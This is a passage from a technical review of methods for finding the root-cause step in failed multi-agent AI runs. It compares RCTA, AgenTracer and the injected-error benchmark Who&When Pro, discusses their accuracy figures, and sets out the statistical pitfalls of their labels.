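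The second stage looks for *handoffs*, recorded messages in which one agent instructs another. If the suspect step belongs to an agent that carries out or verifies work, RCTA retrieves the last instruction that agent received before the step. Otherwise, it uses the last handoff before the step as context. The judge then decides whether the error was already in the instruction or first appeared when the agent carried it out. A final check confirms that the answer names a valid role and step and that the handoffs it cites exist.

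At step 27 of a 162-step coding run, an agent asked another to write a new parser for a package tool's output but didn't say to connect the parser to the function that lists installed packages. The annotators marked this instruction as the root cause. RCTA found it with all four models that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail, and none of the other five methods found it with any of them. The researchers chose this example because RCTA succeeded on it, so it doesn't show how often RCTA finds a root cause that the other methods miss.

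Probably only the first stage would help with the Fort Lauderdale trip. A summary of the segment around step 73 might mention that the lodging agent recorded prices as two-night totals, and the judge would then see the original notes beside the search result. RCTA would probably have no instruction to compare with the lodging agent's note, because all the traces with explicit handoffs in the 200-trace sample came from the two coding sources.

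RCTA's biggest lead was on SWE-bench Pro, one of the two coding sources, where it scored 38.3% and ECHO scored 7.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2, the other coding source, the scores were 26.2% and 21.4%, a difference of two traces out of 42. RCTA's accuracy also fell less as traces got longer. It went from 34.8% in the shortest group (10 to 63 steps) to 23.6% in the longest (more than 220 steps), while the all-at-once judge fell from 21.4% to 1.9% and ECHO from 27.9% to 6.1%. The groups contain different kinds of tasks, so length may not be the only reason.

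It is unclear which part of RCTA produces its lead. Zhang and colleagues removed each part in turn on the 200-trace sample, where the full method had a step accuracy of 28.0%. Accuracy fell to 24.5% without the handoffs, 25.0% without the comparison of instruction and execution, and 26.5% without the final check. It fell most, to 22.0%, when they replaced the chosen steps and summaries with evenly spaced excerpts. None of these drops was statistically significant.

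The version with evenly spaced excerpts still scored much higher than ECHO's 13.0% on the same traces, although the settings weren't identical. A good part of the advantage may therefore come from something other than retrieval or tracing, possibly the final prompt, which closely follows the benchmark's definition of a root cause, including its rule for instructions. That would also fit RCTA's smaller lead on Who&When, where the annotators followed different guidelines.

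RCTA is therefore weak evidence for causal methods. It checks one kind of dependency, from an instruction to the step that carried it out, but a model does this by reading the trace. The methods also didn't all use the same number of tokens, so some of RCTA's lead could come from extra computation.

Even the best method, RCTA, finds only 24.1% of root causes, well below the 40.3% of cases in which two human annotators independently chose the same step. With each of the four models, RCTA found between 23 and 35 labelled steps in the 200-trace sample that all five other methods missed, and at least one of the others found between 27 and 40 that RCTA missed. A developer could therefore find more root causes by running two different methods and checking the step each one picks. For 56 of the 200 traces, though, no method found the labelled step with any model.

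A rule that always named the role most often blamed in each source would score 40.3% on identifying the responsible role. That beats every method except RCTA, although the rule has the advantage of using the benchmark's own labels. The low scores come largely from TravelPlanner, which supplied 60% of the traces. The five methods other than RCTA named the right role in at most 7.4% of TravelPlanner traces, while RCTA did so in 41.2%. A poor overall score may therefore reflect TravelPlanner's unusual division of roles more than a general inability to assign blame.

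### Answer keys made by changing the run

All the scores so far measure agreement with people who read the logs. Labels from interventions would match the definition of a decisive error more closely. *AgenTracer* produces such labels in two ways, using runs from six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

For a failed run, DeepSeek-R1 receives the trace, any error messages and the correct solution. It goes through the steps in order, proposing a small correction that shouldn't reveal the whole solution, and the system reruns the steps that follow. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. For a successful run, the procedure corrupts randomly chosen steps, and if the run then fails, the corrupted step becomes the label. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled traces.

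These labels are more direct than human estimates, but chance can distort them. The search through a failed run stops at the first success, after only one rerun per step. Suppose the real cause is the eighth step and that reruns after a harmless correction succeed 10% of the time. The search would then stop too early with probability

1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52

More than half of such labels would point to a step before the real cause. A correction that reveals part of the answer could also make the search stop too early.

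Corrupted runs have the opposite problem, because a run can fail by chance after a harmless change. When Huang and colleagues restarted successful Magentic-One runs unedited, most of them failed. On a system that unstable, most harmless corruptions would look decisive. Math and coding agents may be far more stable, but only unedited reruns could show how many of the labels are right.

Qwen3-8B learned from these traces through reinforcement learning and became AgenTracer-8B. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent and half for the step. The step part of the reward was

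exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance from the labelled step. An exact answer earned 1, an answer one step away 0.61, and an answer three steps away about 0.01. The judge therefore got some credit for coming close, which makes learning easier when exact answers are rare at first.

This table gives step accuracy for methods without access to the correct answer. The first three columns use held-out traces from the same collection as the training data, with labels made by intervention. The last two use Who&When's human labels.

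| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Assistant tasks | Who&When, short logs | Who&When, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 13.0% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.0% | 26.6% | 25.7% | 21.9% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.2% | 18.5% | 21.8% | 29.5% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.0% | 46.0% | 29.8% | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 18.9% | 57.6% | 35.6% | 37.3% | 20.7% |

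Training on these labels clearly helped the small model match human labels, which is some evidence for making labels by intervention. Part of the improvement may come from better step numbering, since Qwen3-8B started far below chance on the short logs. The training tasks also included GAIA, which supplied 128 of the 184 Who&When logs, so the judge may have seen similar questions even though the logs were new.

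AgenTracer-8B beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 6 to 12 points on intervention labels, the kind it was trained on, but the two were about even on the human labels in Who&When. Perhaps the intervention labels are more accurate and the human labels are too noisy to show which model is better. Or AgenTracer-8B may have learned the biases of the labelling procedure, such as any tendency to stop too early. These scores can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a set of traces with both human labels and labels from many reruns could.

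### Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

*Who&When Pro* uses injected errors on a much larger scale, with 12,326 failed traces from 26 benchmarks in three modalities. It creates each trace by replaying the first part of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. Because the steps before the injection come from a run that succeeded, an earlier mistake is unlikely to be the real cause of the failure, although bad luck after the injection could be.

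High scores on these traces don't necessarily show that a method can diagnose failures. The judges that Xu and Gao trained on the ALFAgent runs scored almost 100%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, by detecting where the agent's written reasoning stopped. Natural failures contain no such marker. The flaw is limited to one agent's recorded format and doesn't invalidate the whole benchmark.

Traces with injected failures also tend to be shorter. According to Zhang and colleagues, the traces in Who&When Pro average 7.5 steps, compared with 156.3 in LongRCA Bench, though some of the gap arises because the two benchmarks divide runs into steps differently. In a trace of seven or eight steps, an error has few steps in which to go unnoticed, and a random guess at the faulty step has about a 13% chance of being right.

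Xu and Gao's test on AFTraj is the only direct comparison of injected and natural errors in the same benchmark, and it is inconclusive. The two sets of failures came from different mixes of tasks, and 55 natural failures are too few to measure well any difference that remains after accounting for this.

A more basic difference between injected and natural failures is the number of errors. An injected failure starts from a run that was going well, so the first serious mistake in the trace is nearly always the labelled one. Natural failures contain more errors, and most of those that Qi and colleagues found weren't critical. A judge could score well on injected failures by finding the first mistake, and still be unable to tell a decisive error from the harmless or repaired ones around it.
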